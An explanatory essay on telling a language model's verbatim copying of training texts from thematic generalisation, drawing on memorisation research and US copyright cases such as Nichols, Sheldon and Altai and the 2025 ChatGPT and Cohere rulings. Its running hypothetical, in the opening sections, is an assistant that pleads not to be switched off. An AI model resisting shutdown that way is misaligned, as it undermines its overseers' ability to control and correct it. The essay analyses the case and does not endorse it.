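# Judging whether a language model's behaviour reflects themes in its training data or copies of particular texts

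## What does it mean for a model to copy a text, and what to take up its theme?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. It learns to do this from training data such as books, web pages, code and conversations, more than any person could read. When the model behaves in some way, its developers often want to know what in that data caused it. The model may be repeating a few particular texts, or it may be following a pattern that runs through many texts, each of which has little influence on its own.

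Suppose a user tells an assistant model that the company will switch it off tonight, and the model pleads to stay on, though nobody instructed it to. It may be repeating lines from a few stories in its training data in which a computer begs for its life. Or it may have learned from countless texts in which someone under threat tries to go on existing (prisoners, patients, robots, firms near bankruptcy), absorbing what these have in common although they share no wording. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) examines a real reply of this kind and uses a prediction to distinguish the two explanations. If the model spliced together training sequences, the sequences with the most influence on the reply should express nearly identical thoughts. If they resemble the reply only in theme, the model has probably formed some higher-level concept.

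### How training puts text into a model

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In their standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the example "So long and thanks for". With the vocabulary cut down to four words, their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the model draws one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

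In training, nobody has to supply the right answer, because it is the next word of the document. The loss measures how badly the model predicted that word. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the document continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is about 2.53. A model that was certain of the right word would have a loss of zero.

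The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. For each weight, the training program works out how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The full list of these slopes is the gradient. The program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss for that weight

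After the step, "all" is a little more probable following those words. Training repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

Every training text makes small adjustments to the same weights, and no text is stored separately. A story with an unusual phrase shifts the weights towards that phrase, but few other texts shift them the same way. Stories in which a threatened character asks for mercy also shift the weights towards that general pattern, and their effects add up. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an essay on the theory of learning, gives these more frequent and consistent updates as a reason why models tend to learn shared structure sooner than idiosyncrasies. A model can still learn the unusual phrase, especially if the text recurs in the data. The essay's broader point is that a model can learn the common pattern and also memorize the oddities.

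This first and largest stage is pre-training, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls its product a base model. Developers then adjust the base model in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, they reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't. Both methods change the weights the model learned in pre-training.

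In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a base model learns to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Because the Assistant is an AI, the model draws on the AIs in its training text. Many of those are poor examples, such as the Terminator and HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They add that comfort with being turned off is rare in fiction. A plea against shutdown could therefore come from pre-training even if nothing in post-training encouraged it. Their account makes it plausible that such a plea reflects a theme in the training data, but it doesn't exclude copying, because a model simulating a character like HAL might also quote HAL.

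### One reply and a standing tendency

A single plea is an event, but developers worry about a disposition, meaning a stable tendency to act in a certain way across many situations. The philosophers' usual example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), is a glass that is disposed to shatter when struck. The glass has this disposition even if nobody ever strikes it, so its history may never show what it would do.

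A language model's disposition has to be defined as a probability of responding in a certain way, across a range of situations and not just to one form of words. A simpler definition says that a thing is disposed to give a response to a stimulus just when it would give that response if it met the stimulus. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls this definition simple but false, because dispositions come and go, and the stimulus itself may remove one before the response can occur. This problem mostly does not arise for a language model in ordinary use because, as Jurafsky and Martin note, a prompt does not change the weights. But each reply depends partly on chance, so a model may answer the same shutdown notice with a plea on one occasion and a polite farewell on the next.

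That range helps distinguish the two explanations. If the model is reciting remembered lines, the plea should appear mainly when the conversation resembles the story they came from, and less often when the user announces the shutdown in the language of an IT memo, or in Turkish. If the model has absorbed a pattern about threatened agents, the plea should still appear after the rewording, and the model might also act on the pattern, for example by delaying a task that ends with its own replacement. This inference can fail, because a model could consistently recite the same famous line whenever an off switch is mentioned.

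Researchers disagree about whether current models have stable dispositions at all. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, take the term from psychology, where it means the underlying tendencies that shape people's responses in social contexts. They look for such tendencies in the advice a model gives in realistic scenarios, because its answers to a personality questionnaire may not match its behaviour. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) is more sceptical, as its title indicates. In the switch-off case, therefore, one eloquent paragraph about wanting to live is weak evidence of a disposition and no evidence that the model wants to live.

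### From the same words to the same theme

Suppose the training data contains a story about a computer that runs a lighthouse. The keeper, Marta, tells the computer that the council will cut its power at dawn, and it answers, "Leave me the night, Marta, for I have not finished counting the ships." Later, a user tells an assistant model trained on this data that it is about to be switched off. Here are four replies it might give, invented like the story.

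| Relation to the story | The model's reply | What the reply shares with the story |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verbatim copying | "Leave me the night, Marta, for I have not finished counting the ships." | Every word |
| Close paraphrase | "Let me have tonight, Marta, because I still haven't counted all the ships." | The content of the sentence and the order of its parts |
| Reuse of a scene or plot | "Wait until morning, Captain: eleven trains are still out and I haven't ticked them off." | A machine that watches over travellers, a delay until morning, an unfinished count |
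| Thematic generalisation | "I would rather you didn't shut me down, since I think I can still be useful." | An agent under threat asks to continue |

Researchers have named several kinds of copying. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan et al., 2025) uses "verbatim memorisation" for the exact reproduction of a run of training tokens. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) uses "approximate memorisation" for output that resembles training text in content, structure or phrasing without replicating it. *CopyBench* (Chen, Asai et al., 2024) uses "non-literal copying" for stories that match a source at a higher level of abstraction, specifically in their events and characters. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) uses an earlier division into verbatim, paraphrase and idea memorisation. In idea memorisation, the output can reveal information from a training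 passage without using any of its words.

These are positions on a scale, and the boundaries between them are matters of choice. If the first reply used the user's own name instead of "Marta", most people would still call it a copy. Replacing more words one at a time would eventually produce the paraphrase, with no step at which copying plainly stopped. Likewise, removing the trains from the third reply, then the count, then the request to wait until morning would leave the fourth. Anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer must therefore choose a numerical threshold. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* describes a method that counts the edits needed to turn the output into the original, divides by length and applies a cut-off. Chen and colleagues compare a generated story with a list of about twenty events from a novel and count it as copying when more than five of them reappear. A threshold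 of four or seven would also have been reasonable.

A single reply can also open with a memorised phrase, move into paraphrase and end with something no author wrote. Kirchenbauer and colleagues state that their forms of memorisation can occur together. One of them, stylistic memorisation, is hard to place on any single scale because the surface resembles a training text while the content differs. For example, "Leave me the hour, Edmund, for I have not finished salting the soup" keeps the cadence of the lighthouse story but not its machine, threat or theme.

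The number of texts behind a reply is a separate matter from how closely the reply resembles any of them. Exact wording tends to come from few sources and themes from many, but a verbatim film line may have thousands of sources because thousands of web pages quote it, and a rare theme may have only three or four. Near-copies also make sources harder to count. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) argues that slightly altered versions of a passage reinforce one another in a model's memory, so it isn't obvious whether to count ten such versions as one text or ten.

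### Memorisation and generalisation

One can search the training data for a sentence that a model produces, but a word-for-word match doesn't prove that the model remembered it. A model asked to add two numbers may work out the answer and so produce a line that also appears in its training data. A user can also get a model to output almost any string with the right prompt. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) make both points in *How much do language models memorize?* They propose separating what a model retains about a specific dataset (unintended memorisation) from what it has learned about the process that generates such data (generalisation).

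Their measure rests on compression. A text that a model finds probable needs few bits to encode with that model's help: a sentence of probability 1/1,024, for instance, needs ten. To take out whatever general competence can explain, they bring in a second, reference model that stands for general knowledge of this sort of text. When the trained model predicts a text x better than the reference does, the estimate is

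memorised bits ≈ log₂ p(x | trained model) − log₂ p(x | reference model)

and when it predicts x no better, the estimate is zero. Say the lighthouse sentence costs 70 bits under the reference and 10 under the trained model. The trained model then holds about 60 bits specific to that sentence, and memory is the natural explanation. Say the plain request in the fourth reply also stands somewhere in the training data, and costs 30 bits under one model and 29 under the other. Then almost any competent model of English would have found it about as likely, and the match with the training data means little.

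The result depends heavily on the reference model. For real text, Morris and colleagues use a larger model trained on a wider body of data that includes the smaller model's training set. If that larger model has also memorised the lighthouse story, the subtraction hides the smaller model's memorisation. The result also measures how much was memorised without showing whether it was wording or plot. A model that has retained only the plot will still assign somewhat higher probability to the story's actual sentences, so 15 memorised bits could reflect a fragment of wording or good knowledge of the scene.

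Generalisation covers far more than themes. It includes learning grammar and arithmetic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a model that is trained on enough nineteenth-century romantic poetry to write new poems in that style. Thematic generalisation is the narrower case in which a model's behaviour follows a pattern of meaning in the training data and persists when the wording changes.

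### Why the cause matters

If the developers want to stop the pleas and the model is reproducing the lighthouse story and two others like it, they can delete those three documents, along with any altered copies, and train again. The lines should then disappear. If the pleas come from a pattern spread over two hundred thousand texts about threatened agents, deleting those three will do almost nothing. The developers may think they have succeeded, because a search of the model's replies for the old lines will find none, even though the model still produces pleas in new words. Deleting all two hundred thousand texts would not be sensible either, because it would remove much of what the model learns about fear, medicine and war. The developers would have to change the pattern itself, for instance by adding texts in which an AI accepts being switched off.

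Copyright courts have long dealt with a scale of this kind, because a plagiarist can change every word and keep the story. In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures*, the American judge Learned Hand (1930) wrote that "a great number of patterns of increasing generality will fit equally well" upon any work as more of its incidents are left out. Beyond some point, the patterns are only ideas, which anyone may use, but Hand wrote that nobody had ever been able to fix that point or ever could.

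## How do courts separate copied expression from borrowed ideas?

Hand thought nobody could fix the boundary between an idea and its expression, but courts still have to decide which side a disputed work falls on. American judges developed a method for this in cases about plays, films and computer programs, and since 2025 they have been applying it to text that language models write.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

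To win a copyright case in the United States, the plaintiff must prove that they own the copyright, that the defendant actually copied the work, and that the result is substantially similar to the parts of the work that copyright protects. Judge Sidney Stein of the Southern District of New York, a federal trial court, states this rule in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), one of the lawsuits over ChatGPT.

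Plaintiffs can seldom prove copying directly, because there are rarely witnesses. They usually show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are alike in ways coincidence would not explain. Such a resemblance can be strong evidence of copying even when copyright doesn't protect the copied material. For example, if two maps of the same coast both show the same nonexistent village, that is excellent evidence that one mapmaker copied the other. But copyright doesn't protect the village's name, so the owner of the original map couldn't sue over the name alone.

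A defendant who arrived at the same result independently has not infringed, however close the match. In *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures Corporation*, a later case about a film, Hand (1936) imagined someone who had never come across Keats's *Ode on a Grecian Urn* but by some magic composed it afresh. That person would be its author and could copyright it, although anyone could still copy Keats's version. Such a coincidence is very unlikely for a whole ode but quite likely for a short sentence or an obvious plot. Hand added that a denial of copying is more believable if the defendant had other material available that would have served as well.

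Unconscious plagiarism infringes copyright as much as deliberate plagiarism does. The film's writers all swore that they had not used the play in dispute. Hand found that they had, but he did not accuse them of perjury. He wrote that with so many sources in front of them, they might honestly have forgotten what they took, since "memory and fancy merge even in adults".

A plaintiff who proves copying must also show that the defendant took protected expression, because much of any work is free for others to use. Under section 102(b) of the copyright statute, title 17 of the United States Code, copyright does not cover an idea, process, system, method, principle or discovery described in a work, whatever form the description takes. The author of a book on a new accounting method can stop others from reprinting the book, but not from using the method. Facts are also free to use, so a rival may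 report them but may not copy the sentences in which someone else reported them.

### Two comedies about a marriage

In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures*, Judge Learned Hand assumed for the sake of argument that the film company had used Anne Nichols's play, and considered only whether it had taken anything protected by her copyright.

In Nichols's play, *Abie's Irish Rose*, the son of a prosperous Jewish widower in New York has secretly married an Irish Catholic girl, and he introduces her to his father as Jewish. The father is charmed and calls in a rabbi to marry them. Her own father, an equally fierce Catholic, arrives from California with a priest, too late to stop the ceremony, and the priest then marries the couple for a third time. Both fathers disown them. A year later, at Christmas, each man brings presents for a grandchild he has never seen, one for a boy and the other for a girl,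 and they make peace when they find there are twins.

Universal's film *The Cohens and the Kellys* is about two poor families, one Jewish and one Irish, who live side by side and hate each other, as do their dogs. The Jewish family's daughter secretly marries the son of the Irish father, a policeman. Her father inherits a fortune, moves to a mansion and disowns her when he learns of the marriage and the baby. A lawyer then tells him that the money belongs to the Irishman and offers to keep quiet for a share. The Jewish father refuses and walks through the rain to hand over the fortune, and the Irishman agrees to split it with him.

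The two plots show how Hand's "patterns of increasing generality" work in practice. A description of *Abie's Irish Rose* that mentions the false introduction, the three weddings and the twins doesn't fit the film. A more general description, in which two religious zealots oppose their children's marriage until pride in a grandchild softens them, doesn't fit either, because religion plays no part in the film and the grandchild has nothing to do with the reconciliation. A description that fits both works can include only four events: a Jewish father and an Irish father fall out, their children marry, grandchildren arrive, and the fathers make peace. Without the grandchildren and the nationalities, that description is close to the outline of *Romeo and Juliet*.

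This suggests a procedure, and Hand described an earlier decision of his court in similar terms. A court finds the most detailed description that fits both works, then judges whether it is detailed enough to belong to the author. In Nichols's case it wasn't, and even if she had been the first to discover the subject, she could not have stopped others from using it. The procedure narrows the argument, but a court must still decide how much detail is enough. Hand conceded that any line would seem arbitrary but thought this was no excuse for refusing to draw one, and he had no doubt that the film fell on the permitted side.

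Hand reasoned about characters in the same way. If *Twelfth Night* were under copyright, a later writer might infringe by imitating Sir Toby Belch or Malvolio closely enough, but not just by including a riotous knight who disturbs the household or a vain steward who falls for his mistress. The less an author develops a character, the less copyright protects it. Nichols's young lovers were "loving and fertile", Hand wrote, and any playwright could have lovers like that.

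To prove the resemblance, Nichols submitted a chart of the characters common to both works and the emotions each one displayed. Hand dismissed it because its adjectives were too general to be useful. The chart ascribed "love" to both Jewish fathers, for instance, but the father in the play dotes on his son, while the father in the film shows his daughter affection only once, when he has thrown out her lover and sees her distress. "Anger" covered outbursts with quite different causes. The parallels came more from the chart's broad labels than from the works, and many pairs of domestic comedies would have matched nearly as well. A researcher who labels both a training story and a model's reply "fear" and "pleading" could make the same mistake.

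Hand preferred a spectator's impressions to this kind of analysis, and hoped that courts would stop allowing expert witnesses in such cases.

### A film that took the scenes and left the dialogue

Six years later Hand reached the opposite result. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer wanted to film a play called *Dishonored Lady* and was offered the rights for $30,000, but Will Hays, the head of the film producers' association, thought the play obscene. The studio then bought a novel, *Letty Lynton*, and made a film with that title. Both the novel and the play drew on the 1857 trial of Madeleine Smith, a young woman from Glasgow accused of poisoning her lover.

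The film could therefore resemble the play without having copied it. The studio was free to use the trial and the play's general theme, and it had paid to use the novel. The trial judge thought the studio had taken nothing more and dismissed the case. On appeal, Hand compared all four stories.

| | The 1857 trial | The novel | The play | The film |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The unwanted lover | A Jerseyman of French descent | A half-English Swede | An Argentinian dancer | A South American |
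| What he does about her engagement | Threatens to show her letters to her father | Threatens to tell her father, with her letters as proof | Comes to her house and orders her to his rooms | Comes to her house and orders her to his rooms |
| The poison | Arsenic, allegedly in chocolate | Arsenic, in chocolate | Strychnine, in coffee | Strychnine, in a wine glass |
| The alibi | Her sister says they slept in the same bed | A passing cyclist met her on the road | A man says she spent the night with him | A man says she spent the night with him |

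The play and the film share details that differ from both the trial and the novel, so neither older story can explain the similarities. In both the play and the film, the lover tries to win the heroine back with a gaucho song. As he dies, he reaches for the telephone, but she stops him and tells him how much she loathes him. She then wipes away her fingerprints but leaves behind something that incriminates her. A district attorney questions her, instead of the trial in the older versions. She is about to break down when the alibi saves her.

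Hand held that these details, in this order, were the playwrights' expression, even though the film had replaced the dialogue. He reasoned that if copyright protected only dialogue, nobody could infringe the copyright in a pantomime. The studio was liable even though much of the film came from the novel or had no particular source, because taking a substantial part is enough. The appeals court ordered an injunction and damages.

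Hand was applying the rule from *Nichols* to different facts. The most detailed description that fits both comedies is one sentence long, while the one that fits both *Dishonored Lady* and *Letty Lynton* follows a threat, a poisoning and an interrogation scene by scene.

### One program in two versions

Hand's method suits stories, in which an author can do almost anything. It is harder to apply to computer programs because they have to work, which pushes different programmers towards the same solutions. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court on which Hand had sat, dealt with this problem in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.* (1992).

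Computer Associates sold a program that scheduled jobs on IBM mainframes. One component, ADAPTER, translated the program's requests into the form each IBM operating system required, so the rest of the program could run on any of them. Claude Arney, a programmer at the company, left for a competitor, Altai, and took the ADAPTER source code with him. At Altai he wrote a similar component, OSCAR, and he copied about 30% of the code in its first version, OSCAR 3.4, from ADAPTER. Altai's management apparently learned of the copying only when Computer Associates sued.

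Altai then had OSCAR rewritten. It locked away Arney's copy of ADAPTER, excluded him from the project, and gave the work to eight programmers who had not worked on the first version. They worked from a description of the operating system services that Altai's own product needed. Six months later they finished OSCAR 3.5, which contained none of ADAPTER's code.

OSCAR 3.4 was an easy case, and Altai accepted a judgment of $364,444 for it. The appeal concerned OSCAR 3.5. Computer Associates argued that although the code was new, the program had ADAPTER's structure: its flow charts, the relations between its modules, its lists of parameters, and the services it requested from the operating system. The courts assumed that Altai had had access to ADAPTER, so they had to decide whether the structure the two programs shared was protected expression.

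An earlier court had answered such questions by treating a program's purpose as its idea and everything not necessary to that purpose as expression. For software that ran a dental laboratory, the idea was the laboratory's efficient management. The Second Circuit rejected this approach, which allows a program only one idea, its overall purpose, and so protects far too much of the rest of the program. It adopted a three-step procedure instead.

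The first step, abstraction, applies Hand's patterns of increasing generality to code. The court works backwards through the design of the plaintiff's program, starting with the individual instructions. It replaces each group of instructions with a statement of what that group does, and repeats this at higher levels until only the function of the whole program is left.

In the second step, filtration, the court removes from each level the parts the plaintiff cannot own, including the ideas themselves and three other kinds of material.

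- **Merger.** Sometimes there is essentially only one way to express an idea, and protecting the expression would then amount to protecting the idea. "The meeting is at noon on Friday" can hardly be put any other way. In programming, efficiency often has this effect: many designs may be possible in theory, but only one or two are practical.
- **Stock elements**, which lawyers call *scènes à faire*. Some material comes with the subject. An earlier case concerned several works about the Hindenburg airship, all with German beer halls, Nazi greetings and German songs, and the court held that these were standard in any treatment of the period. For programs, the equivalents include the limits of the hardware, compatibility with other software, manufacturers' standards, the demands of the customer's industry and accepted programming practice.
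- **The public domain.** Material that was already free to everyone stays free when an author puts it into a copyrighted work.

The third step is comparison. If anything remains after filtration, the court asks whether the defendant copied any of it and how important the copied part is to the plaintiff's program as a whole.

The operating system services that both programs requested show why the order of the steps matters. An operating system offers only the services its maker built into it, so two components that do the same job on the same machine will request many of the same ones, whoever writes them. Someone who compared the programs before filtering, or without filtering at all, would count every shared request as a sign of copying. The appeals court upheld the finding that OSCAR 3.5 was not substantially similar to ADAPTER.

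Filtration also removes similarities that are weak evidence of copying. The Second Circuit reasoned that if efficiency leads independent programmers to the same design, finding that design in two programs may point to independent creation as readily as to copying. Such a similarity should be left out of the comparison because it proves little, whether or not anyone ought to own the design. Morris and colleagues subtract a reference model's predictions for a similar reason.

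An earlier work can, however, influence a later one that does not infringe it. OSCAR 3.5 would not have existed in that form without ADAPTER. Arney had got the idea of a separate compatibility component from ADAPTER and persuaded Altai to adopt it, and Altai meant the rewrite to keep as much of OSCAR 3.4 as it lawfully could. The court decided only that what remained from ADAPTER in OSCAR 3.5 was not protected expression.

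### Whose eye makes the comparison

In the final comparison, courts usually treat two works as substantially similar if an average lay observer would overlook their differences and conclude that one came from the other. But most works mix protected and unprotected material, and for these New York's federal courts imagine a "more discerning" observer, who looks for similarity only in the elements that copyright protects. An ordinary observer might think two lighthouse stories alike because both have fog, a lonely keeper and a ship in danger. The more discerning observer would disregard those elements and find the stories similar only if they also shared something more specific, such as a computer that begs for one more night because it hasn't finished counting the ships.

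Judges also refer to a work's "total concept and feel". Judge Stein of the Southern District of New York used the phrase in April 2025, along with theme, sequence, pace and setting. It fits awkwardly with filtration, because section 102(b) leaves concepts unprotected, and an observer who judges by overall feel can easily bring back the unprotected material that the court has just removed.

There is a good reason to compare whole works, though, because an author can make something original by selecting and arranging elements that nobody owns. Anyone could use strychnine, a telephone and a district attorney in a story, but *Dishonored Lady* put them into a particular sequence, and a court that excluded them one at a time would have found nothing left to compare. Judges have no formula for how much weight to give the arrangement once its elements are excluded, and a mathematical version of the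 test would need one.

A jury often compares the works. But a judge can rule against the plaintiff without a jury if the works share only unprotected elements, or if no reasonable jury could find them substantially similar.

### Summaries of news and summaries of novels

Judge Stein has ruled twice, with opposite results, on OpenAI's motions to dismiss claims that ChatGPT's summaries take protected expression. On such a motion, the judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and decides whether they could amount to infringement. Granting the motion ends the claim, but denying it only lets the claim proceed and is not a finding that anyone infringed.

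The ruling of 4 April 2025 concerned the Center for Investigative Reporting, a non-profit newsroom that publishes the magazine *Mother Jones*. The Center complained about outputs that reproduced its articles and about "abridgments", detailed summaries by ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, mostly in bullet points. Judge Stein compared the abridgments with the articles and dismissed that part of the claim for good because, as a matter of law, they were not substantially similar. The abridgments arranged the facts differently, used different sentences, and differed from the articles in style, tone and length.

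On 27 October 2025 Judge Stein refused to dismiss a group of authors' claim that ChatGPT's summaries of their books infringed copyright. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reports that he relied on two outputs about novels by George R.R. Martin. One summarised *A Game of Thrones*, and Stein wrote that a reasonable jury applying the more discerning observer's test could find the summary substantially similar to the book. According to IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025), he thought the summary conveyed the novel's overall tone and feel by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes of the original".

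OpenAI had pointed to the April decision, and Stein answered in a footnote that the news summaries had taken only material that nobody can copyright, such as facts. Filtration leaves very different material in the two cases. Removing the facts from an investigative article leaves the reporter's wording and arrangement, and a bulleted summary replaces both. But Martin invented the events of *A Game of Thrones*, such as the execution of Ned Stark, as well as the sentences that describe them. A summary that keeps who did what to whom, and in what order, may therefore keep something that belongs to him.

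The footnote's second reason was that the news summaries differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure. This is less convincing, because a short summary of a long novel differs from the novel in most of the same ways. The contrast between the two rulings therefore has to rest on the difference between reported facts and invented ones.

The law professor Matthew Sag, quoted in Techdirt's *Book Reports Potentially Copyright Infringing, Thanks To Court Attacks On LLMs*, calls the October decision a fundamental assault on the distinction between idea and expression in fiction. Stein had likened ChatGPT's summary of *A Game of Thrones* to works that earlier courts had found substantially similar to their originals, including a 128-page guide to the television series *Twin Peaks*, though he admitted that the summary was less detailed. It is about 580 words long. Sag compared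 it with Wikipedia's plot summary of the same novel, which is about 800 words long and covers much of the same material, and concluded that Stein's reasoning puts thousands of Wikipedia entries at risk.

Sag is right that the summary is very different from the *Twin Peaks* guide. OpenAI counted 305,507 words in the novel, so the summary has about one word for every 527 of Martin's. But length didn't decide the older cases. The summary follows three storylines with named characters through particular turns of the plot, which makes it far more specific than the four things that the two comedies shared in *Nichols*. But it has nothing like the moment-by-moment correspondence that Hand found in *Letty Lynton*. It falls between those two cases, where reasonable people could disagree, and that is an argument for letting the claim proceed. It doesn't excuse Stein's mention of "themes", because he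 listed stock themes and abstract ideas in the same opinion among the things that copyright does not cover.

Some of the criticism also overstates the ruling. Stein decided only what a jury could find, but Techdirt reports that a judge ruled such summaries "very likely infringing". That phrase is Sag's description of what the opinion suggests.

The authors also had to allege actual copying, and according to Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), Stein held that they had done so adequately. If the book was in the language model's training data, access is hardly in doubt, but the data may also include reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia's own summary, any of which could have supplied the plot. Hand's remark about other material that would have served as well applies directly. A copy of a copy can still infringe, so this may not help OpenAI much, but the summary's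 likeness to the novel doesn't show which training texts produced it.

### What the Cohere ruling adds

A second judge of the same court, Colleen McMahon, considered news summaries on 13 November 2025. Fourteen news and magazine publishers had sued the Canadian company Cohere, as Tobitt (2025) reports in *News publishers win first round of copyright claim against AI start-up Cohere*. Cohere argued that many of the summaries by its model, Command, put the abstracted facts into new and original sentences, much like the summaries that Stein had found lawful in April.

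McMahon refused to dismiss the claim because the publishers' examples did not fit that description. *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025), a post on the AI litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, goes through the 75 outputs, of which 50 were verbatim copies of articles and 25 mixed verbatim copying with close paraphrase. The decision is therefore easy to reconcile with Stein's April ruling, and gives little guidance on summaries that are entirely reworded. It does show that calling an output a summary matters little, because the judge looked at the sentences in it.

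Cohere objected that the publishers' investigators had broken its terms of use to obtain these outputs. McMahon thought this irrelevant at such an early stage. ChatGPT Is Eating the World predicts that the objection will carry more weight later, since a copy that only a skilled investigator can extract is weaker evidence of what the model does for ordinary users. Similarly, an output that took great effort to obtain is weak evidence that a model has a stable disposition.

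Some of the disputed text may not come from training. Copilot summarises pages it finds through Microsoft's search engine, and Cohere advertised Command's ability to search the web for the latest news. A model can reproduce an article because it memorised it or because it has just retrieved it, and an observer can't tell which happened by comparing the output with the original. The difference matters to anyone tracing behaviour to training data, because deleting the article from that data wouldn't stop a model from looking it up and copying it.

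### The motions pending in late 2026

The next decision in the OpenAI litigation may add little on the question of similarity, because the main issue is whether training a model on copyrighted works is fair use, a defence that excuses some copying that would otherwise infringe. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on the ground that the important facts are not in dispute. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November and had not ruled as of 11 November.

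In the book cases, OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the summaries the authors object to as short, high-level factual recitations of plot and main characters, no different from those on Wikipedia or Goodreads. Calling a novel's plot "factual" is contentious, because Stein had let the authors' claim proceed on the basis that plot and characters are copyrightable elements. OpenAI also argues, in a footnote, that a claim about any particular output would need its own analysis of substantial similarity, and that Stein can decide whether the training was lawful without that analysis. If he agrees, he could rule on fair use and still leave open whether ChatGPT's 580 words about *A Game of Thrones* took Martin's expression or only his ideas.

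## How is word-for-word reproduction measured?

Researchers who study memorisation usually start with a training text and test whether a model will reproduce it, whereas a court that has a novel and a summary can compare the two directly.

### From a yes-or-no test to a probability

Researchers usually split a training passage in two, give the model the first part (the prefix), and check whether it continues with the second part (the suffix) word for word. Each part is often 50 tokens long. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) call this discoverable extraction in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. Most studies use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token instead of drawing one at random, so the test gives a yes-or-no result for each passage.

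Greedy decoding can miss text that the model would readily produce. Hayes and colleagues give an example from Pythia 12B, an open model trained on a public text collection called the Pile. The model ranked the correct token first for each of the first 36 tokens of a suffix but second for the 37th, so greedy decoding took a different token there and never returned to the passage. When the model instead drew each token at random from the 40 most likely, it had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix.

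Hayes and colleagues therefore measure that chance. The probability of an exact copy in one attempt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

p = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(last token)

The probability of at least one exact copy in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the invented lighthouse story, the prefix is "Leave me the night, Marta," and the suffix is "for I have not finished counting the ships". Suppose each word is one token, and the model gives seven of the suffix's eight words a probability of 0.9 each, but after "finished" it gives "my" 0.5 and "counting" only 0.4. Greedy decoding picks "my", so the test records no extraction. Yet p is 0.9⁷ × 0.4, or about 0.19. The model will produce the exact line about once in five attempts, and 15 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

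The measured rate depends a good deal on the method. Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 passages from the Enron company emails in the Pile. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B, while random sampling with unlimited attempts extracted 9.04%. For the larger Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. But greedy decoding can also overstate how much copied text an ordinary user would see. With Pythia 2.8B, sampling needed more than 17 attempts per passage to match the greedy rate, even when the researchers counted every passage that had at least an even chance of appearing in those attempts.

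### Training with and without the text

Neither test shows why the model can continue the passage. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, compare models that trained on a document with models that did not:

memorisation of x = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

Accuracy here is the share of tokens that a model predicts correctly from the preceding ones. If models trained on the lighthouse story get seven of the eight words right on average, and models not trained on it get three, the story's score is 0.875 − 0.375 = 0.5.

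Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models for each of three datasets, each model on a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models had seen any given document and about 300 had not. Among news articles, an announcement printed entirely in capitals scored 0.65, a soup recipe 0.58 and a report about a suspended Texas student 0.28. Two notices about newly issued stock options scored only 0.04 because they followed the same template with different company names, and a model that had never seen either notice could predict most of its text from similar ones.

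This is the most direct of the measures because it tests the effect of changing the training data. It is impractical for a large model, though, because it requires training the model hundreds of times. A low score is also ambiguous, since it can mean either that the text is easy to guess or that the training data contains so many copies that removing one makes no difference. For example, a famous film line could score near zero even though the model recites it perfectly.

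### Text that a model can guess

A model can produce some exact matches without having memorised the particular text. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples such as a run of dates, the letters of the alphabet and a numbered list of American presidents with their terms of office. In ordinary use, many matches are stock phrases. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) includes a string from Google's Gemini 1.5 models about the sun dipping below the horizon, which could come from many different stories.

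A prompt can also make a model output text that was not in its training data. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked a model to repeat passages that they supplied, and it repeated unseen passages as reliably as training text. They also tried a published method of searching for a short prompt that makes the model output a chosen sentence. The method worked as well for a remark that the athlete Jalen Brunson made years after the model's training ended as it did for Wayne Gretzky's much-quoted line about missing every shot you don't take.

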